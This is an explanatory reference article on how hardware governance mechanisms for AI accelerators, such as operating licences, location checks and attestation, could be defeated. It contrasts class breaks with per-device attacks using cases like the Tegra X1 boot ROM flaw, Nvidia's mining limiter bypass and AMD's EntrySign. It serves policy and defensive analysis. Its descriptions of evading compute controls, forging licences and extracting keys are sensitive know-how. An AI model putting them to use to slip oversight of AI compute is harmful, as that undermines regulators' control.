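# Class breaks and per-device attacks on AI chip governance mechanisms

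## What are governance mechanisms on AI chips, and what is a class break?

A governance mechanism on an AI chip is a function in the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware) or its enclosure that reports or limits how the owner uses the chip. The AI chips discussed here are accelerators, which are processors built for AI computation, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. A class break is an attack that, once found, defeats every unit of a type with little extra work per unit. In a per-device attack, the attacker must repeat the main work on each unit. The difference matters because developers use so many accelerators that unlocking a single one gains an attacker very little. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), training a leading model may take more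 than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators.

Much of the interest in these mechanisms comes from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the restrictions are hard to enforce. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described one smuggling case in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. US officials at the time had no reliable way to find out who held a chip after export, whereas a mechanism inside the chip would stay with it wherever it was shipped.

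### Four mechanisms

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops or slows down. It requires a meter that counts some quantity while the chip works, and a throttle that stops or slows the chip when the count reaches the licensed amount. Designers can meter elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory, among other things. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, chose clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, because every AI chip can count them and they closely track hours of use. The example licence in that design covers 10^15 cycles, or just under six days for a chip running at 2 gigahertz. Expiry replaces a remote "off" signal, which, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would not reliably reach a chip in an unknown, shielded place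 with no internet connection.

Location verification, the mechanism behind the Chip Security Act (a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025), uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a device key, a secret that only this chip holds, and the server times the exchange. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal had to go both ways. Using several servers narrows the area further. An owner who delays the replies only makes the chip look farther away, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then assume it is somewhere it isn't allowed. A more serious evasion is to copy the device key to another machine, which then answers from a permitted country.

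Limits on how many chips may be connected target large training runs, in which thousands of accelerators exchange data at high speed. In one version, the fixed set, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod whose members communicate quickly with each other and only slowly with anything outside. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, under which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it connects to and accepts no more than a set number, which only a regulator or similar authority can change. Smaller jobs would run as before. Of the four mechanisms, this one probably depends most on how developers train their models. If they learn to train well over slow links between distant sites, the limit would become much less effective, while licences and location checks would be less affected.

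Workload attestation reports what a chip has done but does not restrict the chip by itself. An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state. In this case it would cover how many operations the chip performed, whether the pattern looks like AI training or, in more ambitious proposals, what data went into a model. Ideally, the chip would take these measurements inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the owner's other software, and sign them with its device key. A regulator could then check that the figures came from that chip without seeing the developer's code or data. An owner can evade attestation without tampering with the hardware, for example by padding a workload with irrelevant computation so that it no longer resembles training, or by splitting it across several data centres.

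### One licence from request to approval

Petrie's 2024 design is the easiest to follow, since it needs only security features that the H100 already appears to have. It uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

When a typical chip powers up, the first code it runs is in the boot ROM, a memory that can't be changed after manufacture. In a step called secure boot, this code checks that the firmware is signed with the manufacturer's key before letting it run. (On the H100, a companion security device authenticates the GPU's firmware.) Nothing checks the boot ROM itself, which belongs to the root of trust, the small part of a chip or board whose correct behaviour all other security checks depend on. A counter that can only go up blocks older firmware, which would have a genuine signature but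 no licensing code.

The firmware checks its memory for an unused licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and the chip does no computing. The owner then reads the chip's device ID and sends it to the regulator, by email if need be, so the chip can stay off the internet. Before issuing a licence, the regulator may ask for an attestation, which is a statement of the chip's firmware version and the licences it has used, signed with the chip's device key. This makes it harder for the owner to stockpile licences. If the regulator is satisfied, it writes a short file containing the device ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, and signs the file with its own signing key.

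Back at the chip, the firmware makes four checks:

1. The device ID in the licence is the chip's own.
2. The licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. The allowance is a reasonable figure (a negative one would fail).
4. The signature matches the regulator's public key.

That public key is stored in the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature protects it too. If the checks pass, the chip records the licence number, starts work and counts down the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

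Petrie's 2025 design moves the check into the chip's circuits. The chip generates a random number for each request, the regulator signs a licence valid only for that number, and the chip verifies the signature using a public key wired into the silicon. An old licence therefore can't be reused, and replacing the firmware doesn't change the key.

The firmware version relies mostly on the boot ROM, the firmware and both public keys, which are identical on every chip of the model. The device ID, the device key and the record of used licences are specific to each chip. An attacker who finds a mistake in the shared parts has found it on every chip, and anyone who stole the regulator's private key could write licences for all of them.

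### Class breaks and per-device attacks

In *Class Breaks* (2016), the security writer Bruce Schneier defines a class break as a vulnerability that breaks "not just one system, but an entire class of systems". His example is door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with another of the same design. With the electronic locks found in hotels, an attacker may discover a design flaw that lets one key card open every door. If the attacker publishes the software, people with no skill can open the doors too.

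Schneier compares the two kinds of risk to ones insurers face. Burglaries and house fires strike a few homes in a neighbourhood each year, whereas a flood hits everybody or nobody. Schneier says the comparison is imperfect because attackers, unlike floods, study the defences and look for the place where they can do the most damage. They also keep using a class break until somebody fixes it.

Copy protection has produced many class breaks, because it depends on a secret stored in a device that the seller hands to the attacker. *Class Break of TiVoToGo DRM*, a post on Schneier's website, describes a typical one. Hobbyists reverse-engineered the protection on recordings from TiVo, a digital video recorder, and released a free program that let others remove it without repeating that work.

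The same technique can produce either a class break or a per-device attack. Anderson (2020), in the chapter *Tamper Resistance* of *Security Engineering*, contrasts two smartcards. Pay-television cards often held one secret key common to all subscribers, so a pirate who extracted it from one card could manufacture counterfeits in quantity. A thief who breaks a bank card can steal only from the account behind that card. Both attacks may take the same equipment and weeks of work, but they differ in how many cards or accounts the extracted secret compromises, which the system's designers decided in advance.

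A related phrase, "break once, run everywhere" (BORE), came up in a September 2002 mailing-list argument about Palladium, Microsoft's plan for security hardware in personal computers. Peter Biddle, who worked on Palladium, maintained that the design resisted such attacks because each machine protected its secrets with a unique key, so hacking one machine revealed nothing about the secrets on another. Wagner (2002), in the message *Cryptogram*, answered that this depends on the application. In Wagner's example of a record company's music files, the same song sits on every customer's machine, so an attacker who extracts it from one machine doesn't need to break the others.

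Attackers can't copy computing power the way they can copy a song, which helps the defender because an attacker who frees one chip gains only that chip. But attackers can copy a method, a program or a key, and whether it works on the next chip depends on what the two chips share. This reference uses the term "one-for-many attacks" for cases in between, where breaking one or a few chips frees many others that stay intact.

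### The owner as attacker

In ordinary computer security, a machine's owner and its manufacturer both want it to be secure. The owner keeps intruders out, installs updates, and complains when something goes wrong. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip security developed largely to protect users' secrets under this arrangement, whereas with governance mechanisms the user may be the attacker. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) accordingly uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get past a mechanism, including a company that only wants to evade a regulation. Anderson observes that printer makers and sellers of protected media already have business models that make the customer the enemy.

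Unlike an ordinary intruder, a chip's owner has the chip in their building for years, can practise on spare chips, and may be willing to ruin a few. CNAS wrote in its 2024 working paper that the H100's protections for confidential data cannot withstand an adversary with physical access. Flaws are also harder to fix, because an owner who benefits from one has no wish to install the update that removes it. A regulator can partly address this by withholding the next operating licence until the owner updates the firmware, but that won't work if the flaw is in the licence check itself.

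How strong a mechanism must be depends on what its attackers will risk. CNAS distinguishes three settings, whose definitions O'Gara and colleagues adopt:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to escape detection.
- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out.

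The risk of discovery deters covert attackers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong essay, uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: cheating is not worthwhile when the likelihood of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Attacks that leave marks on each chip are less worthwhile by this rule because they are easier to detect. If a tenth of the chips in a data centre bear visible signs of tampering, an inspector who examines thirty at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. CNAS therefore thinks that tamper-evident chips, which show signs of past interference, could be enough where occasional inspections are possible. An openly adversarial state that holds smuggled accelerators on its own territory admits no inspectors, so only the difficulty and price of the attack limit what it can do.

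### How the cost of an attack should scale

An attack has a fixed cost *F*, which the attacker spends once to develop it, and a marginal cost *m* for each chip. Unlocking *n* chips therefore costs roughly *F* + *mn*, or *F*/*n* + *m* per chip. In a class break, *m* is close to zero, so even a very expensive discovery becomes cheap per chip when spread over tens of thousands of accelerators. A per-device attack has a larger *m*, and its cost per chip never falls below that amount, however many chips the attacker unlocks.

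Chris Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who likens the mechanisms to copy protection on digital media, argues that defeating one must be extremely costly, and that the cost should grow at least in proportion to the number of devices. In one of Rohlf's examples, every chip has the same memory-safety flaw, a common kind of programming error that can let an attacker run their own code, so one attack works on all of them and is very cheap. In the other, the attacker must use custom hardware on each chip to extract its unique key, and the total cost could be far higher. That key would come from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose random manufacturing variations make its output different on every chip. Rohlf adds that designers should assume an adversary will find and use any flaw, and that the whole scheme protects nothing if equally powerful chips without the mechanism are on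 sale.

The cost of an attack must be high for each chip, as well as scale linearly with the number of chips. An attack that cost $200 per chip would scale linearly, but it would not deter someone who wanted an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars. Petrie's 2025 design is meant to protect groups of 10,000 chips or more, mainly against a secret project with about $1 billion to spend, which is $100,000 per chip for a group of 10,000.

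## Which failures defeat every chip of a model at once?

Accelerators of one model ship with the same circuits, boot ROM, firmware and public keys. A class break comes from a fault in one of these shared parts, or from the exposure of a secret that every chip relies on. The manufacturer can fix some of these failures in chips it has already sold, but not others.

| Source of the break | What the chips share | What the attacker gains | Can the manufacturer repair sold chips? |
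|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in updatable firmware | The faulty code | Control of the meter and the licence check | Yes, if the owner installs the update |
| Flaw in boot ROM | The first code each chip runs | Control before any later check starts | Usually not |
| Leaked unrestricted firmware | Trust in the manufacturer's signature | A genuine program without the limit | Only if the chips learn to refuse that version |
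| Stolen signing key | The matching public key | Valid signatures on any firmware or licence | Only if the chips can change to another key |
| Secret stored in every unit | The secret itself | Whatever the secret protects, on every unit | Rarely, if the secret sits in the silicon |
| Failed signature algorithm | The method of checking signatures | The ability to forge them | Only if the checking code is replaceable |
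| Backdoor | An altered circuit or program | A hidden way around the mechanism | Not if it sits in the circuits |

### Flaws in updatable firmware

An attacker would probably look first at the firmware. Rohlf says memory errors are a common weakness of trusted execution environments, which are usually written in C, a language with few automatic safeguards. Rohlf expects that a state could extract a chip's firmware and search it for such errors, and that scrambling the code to hide its workings would not guarantee protection. The state might also steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it.

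The history of attacks on hardware security modules, the hardened computers in which banks keep their keys, supports this. Anderson reports in *Tamper Resistance* that a Cambridge group spent years attacking one leading module, the IBM 4758, and never found a way into its hardware. The successful attacks on high-end modules that Anderson knew of exploited mistakes in logic. In 2019, for example, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a memory error in a Gemalto module by feeding malformed inputs to the emulator (a software imitation of the module) in its development kit. They did not need a real module for this search, but they then confirmed the error on one and wrote code that could install any firmware and read out all the secrets.

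A manufacturer can fix a firmware flaw in its next release, but getting an unwilling owner to install it is hard. A rollback counter, which blocks old firmware, doesn't solve this because it goes up only when the chip moves to a newer version. A chip that never receives the update keeps accepting the flawed version.

### The boot ROM flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1

A flaw in boot ROM is worse, since nothing that runs later can be trusted to correct it. The best-documented case is in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip that powers the Nintendo Switch games console. Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2018 report for the hacking project ReSwitched, describes a mistake in how the boot ROM handled USB messages in its recovery mode. The code did not limit how much data it copied, so a connected computer could overwrite the chip's working memory and take control before the normal security restrictions took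 effect. The attacker could then run any program at the highest level of privilege and read secrets from the chip's fuses, tiny elements that the factory burns to store data permanently.

The attack needs physical access. According to NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker must be able to reach the USB connection and restart the device in recovery mode. The device's owner can easily do both, though a thief working over the internet would struggle to.

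Nvidia could patch this boot ROM only in the factory, by writing small corrections into the fuses during production. The factory then burned another fuse that blocked further changes, whether by owners or by Nvidia. Temkin therefore proposed no fix for devices already in customers' hands.

In April 2018, The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* reported that Temkin believed every Switch then in existence had the flaw. Nintendo had sold 17.79 million of them by 31 March, according to Minotti's *Nintendo Switch has sold nearly 18 million consoles, crushing 14 million target*. Other products with Tegra chips of the same generation or earlier were probably vulnerable too. Nintendo later shipped revised consoles that were reportedly immune, according to Linux Today's *Nintendo Found a Way to Patch an Unpatchable Coldboot Exploit*, but the consoles it had already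 sold kept the flaw. Likewise, if a state had bought or smuggled 20,000 accelerators from an early production run, a later hardware revision would not fix them.

More than one group found the flaw. Temkin had planned to publish on 15 June 2018, partly because another team had said it would sell access to the same exploit or an equivalent one. When a different group released the vulnerability in April, Temkin immediately published everything. Console hackers may want to build a reputation or run their own software, which gives them reasons to publish, but a state that found a similar flaw in an accelerator would have strong reasons to keep it secret. The manufacturer might then go on producing vulnerable chips for years.

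### Nvidia's hash-rate limiter

The closest commercial precedent for a governance mechanism on a GPU is a limit that Nvidia placed on cryptocurrency mining. Miners earned Ethereum by running a particular calculation on graphics cards, and in early 2021 they were buying cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. On 18 February, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card (the program through which a computer operates the card) would recognise Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia told PC Gamer that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented owners from removing the limit, according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*.

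Nvidia then accidentally released a way around the mining limit. The card went on sale on 25 February, and by 16 March testers had confirmed that a new developer driver allowed mining at full speed (Smith 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Nvidia said the driver included internal development code that removed the limit in some configurations. The card's signature check could not block the driver, because its signature was genuine. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but it had no expiry date and copies were already circulating. Every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had contained the limiter, so until this release owners had no version they could go back to in order to avoid it.

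The driver only partly defeated the limit. It worked on Windows, whereas industrial miners preferred Linux, and some other checks still operated, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer. Nvidia restored the limiter in a later driver, version 466.27, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. Nvidia also extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards from late May 2021. Cards already sold would keep their full speed, according to Nvidia's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

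Independent programmers later defeated the limiter in software. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash said its program could unlock every card in the RTX 30 series, either fully or to 90 per cent of its mining speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. The 90 per cent figure applied to cards with a revised limiter that Nvidia had introduced that year. Another program, NBMiner, which a card's owner only had to download, removed the original limit completely on Windows and Linux, according to Neowin's *NBMiner brings 100% Nvidia LHR unlock to Linux for the first time*.

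Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* reports that limited cards made up over 80 per cent of shipments of its then-current generation of GeForce cards in the quarter ending 1 August 2021. Nvidia did not publish the number of limited cards, but it was probably in the millions, since gaming revenue that quarter was $3.06 billion, even though this included chips for consoles.

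The comparison with AI chips has limits because Nvidia's limiter had to tell one kind of computation from another, while an operating licence can stop all computation. The 2022 bypass is therefore more worrying for workload-based restrictions than for licences. But the leaked driver shows a risk for any mechanism that relies on signed software. Engineers need unrestricted versions for testing, and a company might also sell unrestricted chips in some countries. If governed chips accept the same signature, a single copy of the unrestricted firmware can remove their restrictions.

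### Stolen signing keys

An attacker who steals a signing key needs no flaw in the chip. With the manufacturer's key they can sign firmware that has no meter, and with the regulator's key they can write licences for any chip they hold. The random numbers in Petrie's 2025 design don't stop someone with the regulator's key from signing new licences, which the chip cannot distinguish from ones the regulator issued. (Some stolen keys could also switch lawful owners' chips off, which is a separate danger.)

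Organisations usually keep such keys in hardware security modules, and *Tamper Resistance* gives several examples of how these fail. Early modules read their master keys from removable memory chips, which someone could take home. Banks responded by dividing each key between several employees, but in one case a dishonest engineer persuaded the employees to enter their parts through a laptop that recorded what they typed. Researchers examining another module, the Chrysalis-ITS Luna CA3, found code that let an outsider add their own key and use it to authorise the export of live keys. The IBM 4758's hardware was unbroken, but it ran a banking program that would leak keys in response to certain series of commands. An intruder who can get the module to sign what they want may not need to extract the key.

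The regulator's key would probably be more exposed than the manufacturer's. A manufacturer needs its firmware key only when it releases new firmware and can keep it disconnected the rest of the time. Petrie's example licence lasts just under six days, so a regulator licensing 100,000 chips would have to sign more than 17,000 licences a day, and its key would be in use constantly. Longer licences would require fewer signatures but would let a missing chip run for longer.

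Whether the regulator can recover from the theft of a private key depends on where the chip keeps the public key. In Petrie's firmware design, the manufacturer can put a new public key in the next update, but an owner who has the stolen private key will not install it. If the public key is wired into the silicon, the manufacturer can't replace it, even for owners who cooperate.

### One secret in every car

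If every chip of a model holds the same secret, an attacker who extracts it from one chip can use it against all of them. Pirates found this weakness in pay-television cards, and car remotes have had it too. Reading a public key out of a chip does no harm.

KeeLoq is an encryption system used in remotes for garages and cars. *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World* (Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues, 2008) showed that numerous commercial KeeLoq products could be broken by a side-channel attack, which works out secret keys from small variations in a device's power use. Each remote had its own key, but the receivers contained a manufacturer key from which an attacker could work out the keys of individual remotes.

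Cloning a remote by measuring its power use was a quick per-device attack. The attackers needed that remote in the laboratory and recorded about ten measurements, which took only minutes. Once they had extracted the manufacturer key from a receiver, however, they could clone other remotes from a distance by intercepting at most two radio messages. According to the description of the researchers' talk at a conference of the CCC, a German hackers' association, a criminal could outsource the difficult part to specialists. Whoever bought the key would then need no laboratory.

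Volkswagen's keyless entry system had a similar weakness on a larger scale. In *Lock It and Still Lose It* (2016), Garcia, Oswald and colleagues found that the security of most Volkswagen Group vehicles made since 1995 depended on a few master keys. They learned this by reverse-engineering the firmware in some of the group's keyless entry devices, according to Fortune (2016). The group had sold almost 100 million vehicles, Fortune reported. Not all of them used the vulnerable system, but Garcia and colleagues wrote that the weakness affected millions of vehicles worldwide.

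The break opened the doors but didn't defeat the immobiliser, a separate device that keeps the engine from starting without the right key. A thief needed a second attack to steal the car, and such attacks were already known. Anderson writes that class breaks of car remotes noticeably increased car theft. Repairing the cars would have been difficult because a new master key would have to be installed in both the car and its owners' remotes.

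### EntrySign

In 2024, researchers at Google found the same kind of mistake in AMD's Zen processors, which run many servers and personal computers. AMD occasionally issues signed patches to correct the processors' microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out a program. The signature check on these patches relied on a shared secret, a flaw the researchers called EntrySign.

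To check a patch, a processor reduces it to a short fingerprint and checks the signature on that fingerprint. It also uses a fingerprint to confirm that the public key supplied with the patch is AMD's. Both checks are safe only if nobody can make two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers design hash functions to prevent this without relying on a secret. AMD instead used CMAC, a function that relies on a secret key and offers no such protection against someone who knows it. A person with the key can adjust a false patch until its fingerprint matches a genuine patch's.

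Every AMD Zen processor had to contain the same CMAC key to reach the same result. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a message to a security mailing list, quotes Google's explanation that revealing the key from one processor would compromise all the others that used it. An attacker might have read the key from the chip with an electron microscope or worked it out from power measurements. The Google team found the key more easily because the one in an old Zen 1 processor was an example printed in a document by the US standards agency NIST, and AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4. The researchers used the key to forge public keys that the processors accepted as AMD's, which let them make their own patches with valid signatures.

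Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent its customers a fix on 17 December. The news leaked in January 2025, when the computer maker ASUS mentioned the patch on a public web page. The companies announced the vulnerability on 3 February, and Google published the details on 5 March. AMD listed its EPYC server processors from the 7001 series to the 9005 series as affected and added Zen 5 to its notice on 7 April. The notice doesn't give the number of processors sold.

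An attacker needs administrator privileges to load false microcode. That requirement is a significant barrier in ordinary security, but an owner trying to evade a governance mechanism already has those privileges. AMD warned that an attacker could read or alter protected virtual machines, which are meant to be isolated even from the computer's operator. Workload attestation depends on this kind of isolation, so a similar flaw in an accelerator could let its owner falsify the measurements before the chip signed them.

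Unlike Nvidia with the Tegra, AMD could repair processors it had already sold. It replaced CMAC with a secure hash function and updated a separate security processor so that the new check would be in place before the main processor could load a false patch. But in April 2026, more than a year after the announcement, Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) still told administrators that an operating system update wasn't enough to install the repair and that they needed new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer.

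Some owners prefer not to install AMD's fix for EntrySign. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes how researchers use the flaw on unpatched machines to load their own microcode and study the processors. Their purpose is harmless, but like the owner of a governed accelerator, they benefit from the flaw and not from the update. The fix lets a customer renting a protected virtual machine check, through attestation, that the computer has been patched. A regulator could demand the same proof, as long as the owner still needed something from the regulator.

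### When the signature algorithm fails

The EntrySign vulnerability arose because AMD used a sound function for the wrong purpose. A signature algorithm can also fail because somebody finds a better way to solve the mathematical problem behind it. An attacker could then calculate the private key from the public key, which every chip contains. A new key pair would have the same weakness, so the chips would need a different algorithm.

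A signature algorithm built into a chip's circuits cannot be replaced the way software can. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Petrie's design for embedding thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each with compact circuits for checking signatures made with ECDSA, a widely used algorithm based on elliptic curves. The public keys are stored in mask ROM, which is fixed during manufacture. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The blocks are this small because they do only one job. They lack the logic and memory to process a replacement such as ML-DSA, a newer US signature standard that uses different arithmetic and much longer signatures.

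Putting the licence check in firmware only partly solves the problem. The manufacturer could write new firmware that checks licences with a new algorithm, but the boot ROM would still use the old algorithm to decide which firmware may run. An attacker who could forge old signatures could therefore load firmware without the licence check. The update must also be signed with the old algorithm, so the change is safe only if it happens before that algorithm is broken and the chip then stops accepting old signatures.

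Designers therefore have to choose an algorithm many years ahead. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop governance mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely. If a programme began now, its chips might not be common until the early 2030s, and they would stay in use for some time after that.

A large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA, and governments have been preparing to replace it and similar algorithms with ones based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST published one of these, ML-DSA, as a standard in August 2024. Cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in the lattice algorithms than in the older ones, and somebody could find a better attack while the chips are still in use.

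This makes it risky to build either kind of algorithm permanently into a chip, although it doesn't mean that anyone can forge a chip licence today. Replacing an algorithm on a web server is routine maintenance, but replacing one fixed in silicon means replacing the accelerator.

### Backdoors

An attacker could also deliberately put a weakness into the chip during design or manufacture. The factory prints every chip of a model from the same set of patterns, so a change to the patterns, or to the design files behind them, affects every chip made from them. One possible target is the random number generator in Petrie's 2025 design. If an attacker altered it to produce predictable numbers that repeated, an owner could reuse old licences while the rest of the mechanism appeared to work normally.

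*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines opportunities for tampering from design to production and finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. A manufacturer that learned of a backdoor could remove it from updatable firmware, but not from the circuits of finished chips.

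To put a backdoor in a chip's circuits, an attacker must have access to a designer, a supplier or the factory before production starts, perhaps years before the chips are useful, and the backdoor must go undetected in testing. Looking for accidental flaws in chips already on sale is probably easier, though a state with long-standing access to the supply chain might try both.

### How AI changes the cost of finding flaws

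Most of the fixed cost of a class break is skilled labour. Somebody has to extract the code, work out what it does, look for mistakes and test whether they can be exploited. AI systems can now do part of this work. Campana and Bédrune used an emulator to search for flaws in the Gemalto module, and an AI agent could probably do that kind of task.

AI agents do best when a computer can check their results automatically. An agent looking for a way around a licence check can automatically test whether the chip, or an emulator of it, runs without a licence. Circuit flaws would probably be harder to find this way, since an attacker who has only the finished chip lacks the design to test against.

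AI reduces the cost of physical work much less. It can help an attacker plan an experiment or interpret measurements, but somebody still has to open each chip and position the instruments without destroying it. Suppose an attacker wants to unlock 20,000 accelerators. A software break that costs $20 million to find comes to $1,000 per chip, or $100 if AI cuts the cost of the search by 90%. A physical attack that also costs $20 million to develop, but needs another $5,000 of laboratory work on each chip, comes to $6,000 per chip. The same saving on development lowers that to $5,100. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever AI mainly reduces the fixed cost.

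Manufacturers can use the same AI systems to find flaws first, and formal verification may let them rule out some kinds. For boot ROM, though, they have to finish before production, while an attacker can examine the same code years later with better models. Manufacturers can make the code harder to obtain by encrypting the firmware and blocking reads of the boot ROM. The attacker may then need a laboratory to extract the code, but only from one chip, or a few if some are destroyed in the process.

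## Which attacks must be repeated on each chip, and what does each one take?

Attacking a chip's circuits, board or enclosure usually takes some work on every unit, though often far less than the first success took. *Tamper Resistance* reports that reverse-engineering firms in China charged 30 cents for each logic gate (a few transistors that perform one logical operation), so reconstructing a typical smartcard's 100,000 gates cost about $30,000. After that, cloning another card of the same type cost only as much as reading its memory.

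No attacker would reconstruct a whole accelerator this way, because an H100's 80 billion transistors make up roughly 20 billion gates, which would cost $6 billion at the smartcard price. The attacker instead has to find the few thousand gates that matter, and Anderson points out that security logic can be hidden among the billions of other transistors on a large chip. Anyone can rent the equipment and buy the software, but skilled reverse engineers are scarce.

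| Attack | What it achieves | Equipment and skill | Risk to the chip | Work on the next chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-channel attack | Reveals a device key | Measuring equipment and statistical analysis | Low | Record new measurements |
| Fault injection | Makes the chip skip or miscompute a check | Anything from a simple voltage circuit to a $250,000 laser bench | Low for voltage faults, higher for lasers | Repeat the fault, perhaps after every restart |
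| Microprobing | Reads signals inside a running chip | Probing station, usually a FIB, and a trained operator | High | Open the chip and expose the wires again |
| Circuit editing | Permanently disconnects or rewires a check | FIB, specialist operator and knowledge of the layout | High | Repeat every cut and connection |
| Replacing a board component | Puts the attacker's part in place of a security device | Fine soldering and a working imitation | Moderate | Swap the part |
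| Defeating a tamper-responsive enclosure | Gives access to the hardware without setting off the alarm | Precision tools, patience and practice units | High, since one slip can erase the keys | Open the next enclosure just as carefully |

### Side-channel attacks on a device key

To extract a device key from a chip's power use, an attacker makes the chip use the key repeatedly, for example by requesting attestations, and records the power drawn each time. The attacker then uses statistical analysis to find which guesses about the key best fit the recordings. *Tamper Resistance* reports that when the cryptographer Paul Kocher announced an efficient version of this technique in 1998, every smartcard on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable.

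Good defences make the attack much harder. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, protects the encryption on its RP2350 chip by splitting secret values into random parts and shuffling the order of operations. In July 2025 it offered the public $20,000 to break this protection. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), nobody had won almost six months later, so the company switched off the shuffling to make the task easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. It said that side-channel attackers may need hundreds of thousands or even millions of recordings. A state might put in more effort than a $20,000 prize would attract.

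The attack normally leaves the chip undamaged, and what the attacker learns about how one chip leaks helps with the next. But the next chip has a different key, so the attacker must measure its power use too. This took minutes for a KeeLoq car remote. It would probably take longer for an accelerator, which can draw 700 watts, because the variations in power from computing a single signature are tiny by comparison. The attacker could try measuring while most of the chip is idle.

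An attacker who steals a device key can forge attestations or location replies but can't sign operating licences, so the key doesn't unlock the chip it came from. The main version of Petrie's 2025 design stores no secrets on the chip, so a side-channel attack has nothing to extract.

### Fault injection

Fault injection briefly disturbs a chip so that it skips an instruction or stores a wrong value. The attacker can change the supply voltage, send an electromagnetic pulse through a coil, or shine a laser on the silicon. Voltage faults need the cheapest equipment and may leave the chip intact, whereas laser attacks usually require cutting into the package to expose the back of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* put the best commercial laser stations at up to $150,000 and cheaper but effective ones at $10,000. It also reported that two hackers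 planned to publish a design costing about $500.

Most of the work is finding the right moment to inject the fault and, with a laser, the right spot on the chip. These are usually similar on chips of the same design, so repeating the attack can be quick, but the effect often lasts only until the chip restarts. An owner who used a fault to load firmware without a licence check would have to do it again after every restart, on every accelerator. A laser bench is therefore better suited to stealing a secret once than to repeatedly bypassing checks across a data centre. A small circuit fixed to each board could repeat a voltage fault automatically, unless the chip detected it.

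Lasers also become less selective as transistors shrink. Anderson reports that researchers could still change single bits on chips with 28-nanometre features, even though the laser spot was about a micron (1,000 nanometres) wide. An H100 has about 100 transistors per square micron, so a pulse would probably disturb many at once. In Petrie's 2025 design, the attacker would also have to cause faults in thousands of separate security blocks, which could run their checks at random times.

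### The RP2350 challenge

Some of the best public evidence on the effort these attacks take comes from an earlier contest on the same Raspberry Pi chip. The RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip), went on sale in August 2024. It has secure boot, detectors that halt the chip when the supply voltage glitches, and a coprocessor that double-checks critical steps. It stores settings and keys in antifuses, tiny insulators that become permanent conductors when the chip applies a high voltage to them. Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the antifuses within a month. Nobody did, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

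In January 2025, Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four successful entries. Hextree, a security firm the company had hired to test the chip, had found a fifth attack. All five attacks required physical access.

- Aedan Cullen cut the power to the antifuses at a precise moment during start-up. The chip misread its settings and reopened its debugging port, through which engineers can inspect a chip's memory.
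- Marius Muench disturbed the supply voltage so that the chip skipped one instruction and ran unsigned code.
- Kévin Courdesses built a laser system and used it to make the chip check the signature on the wrong data.
- Hextree used electromagnetic pulses to stop the chip from locking part of its memory.
- IOActive, another security firm, read the antifuses directly with a focused ion beam (FIB), a laboratory instrument that can cut into a chip and also produce images of it.

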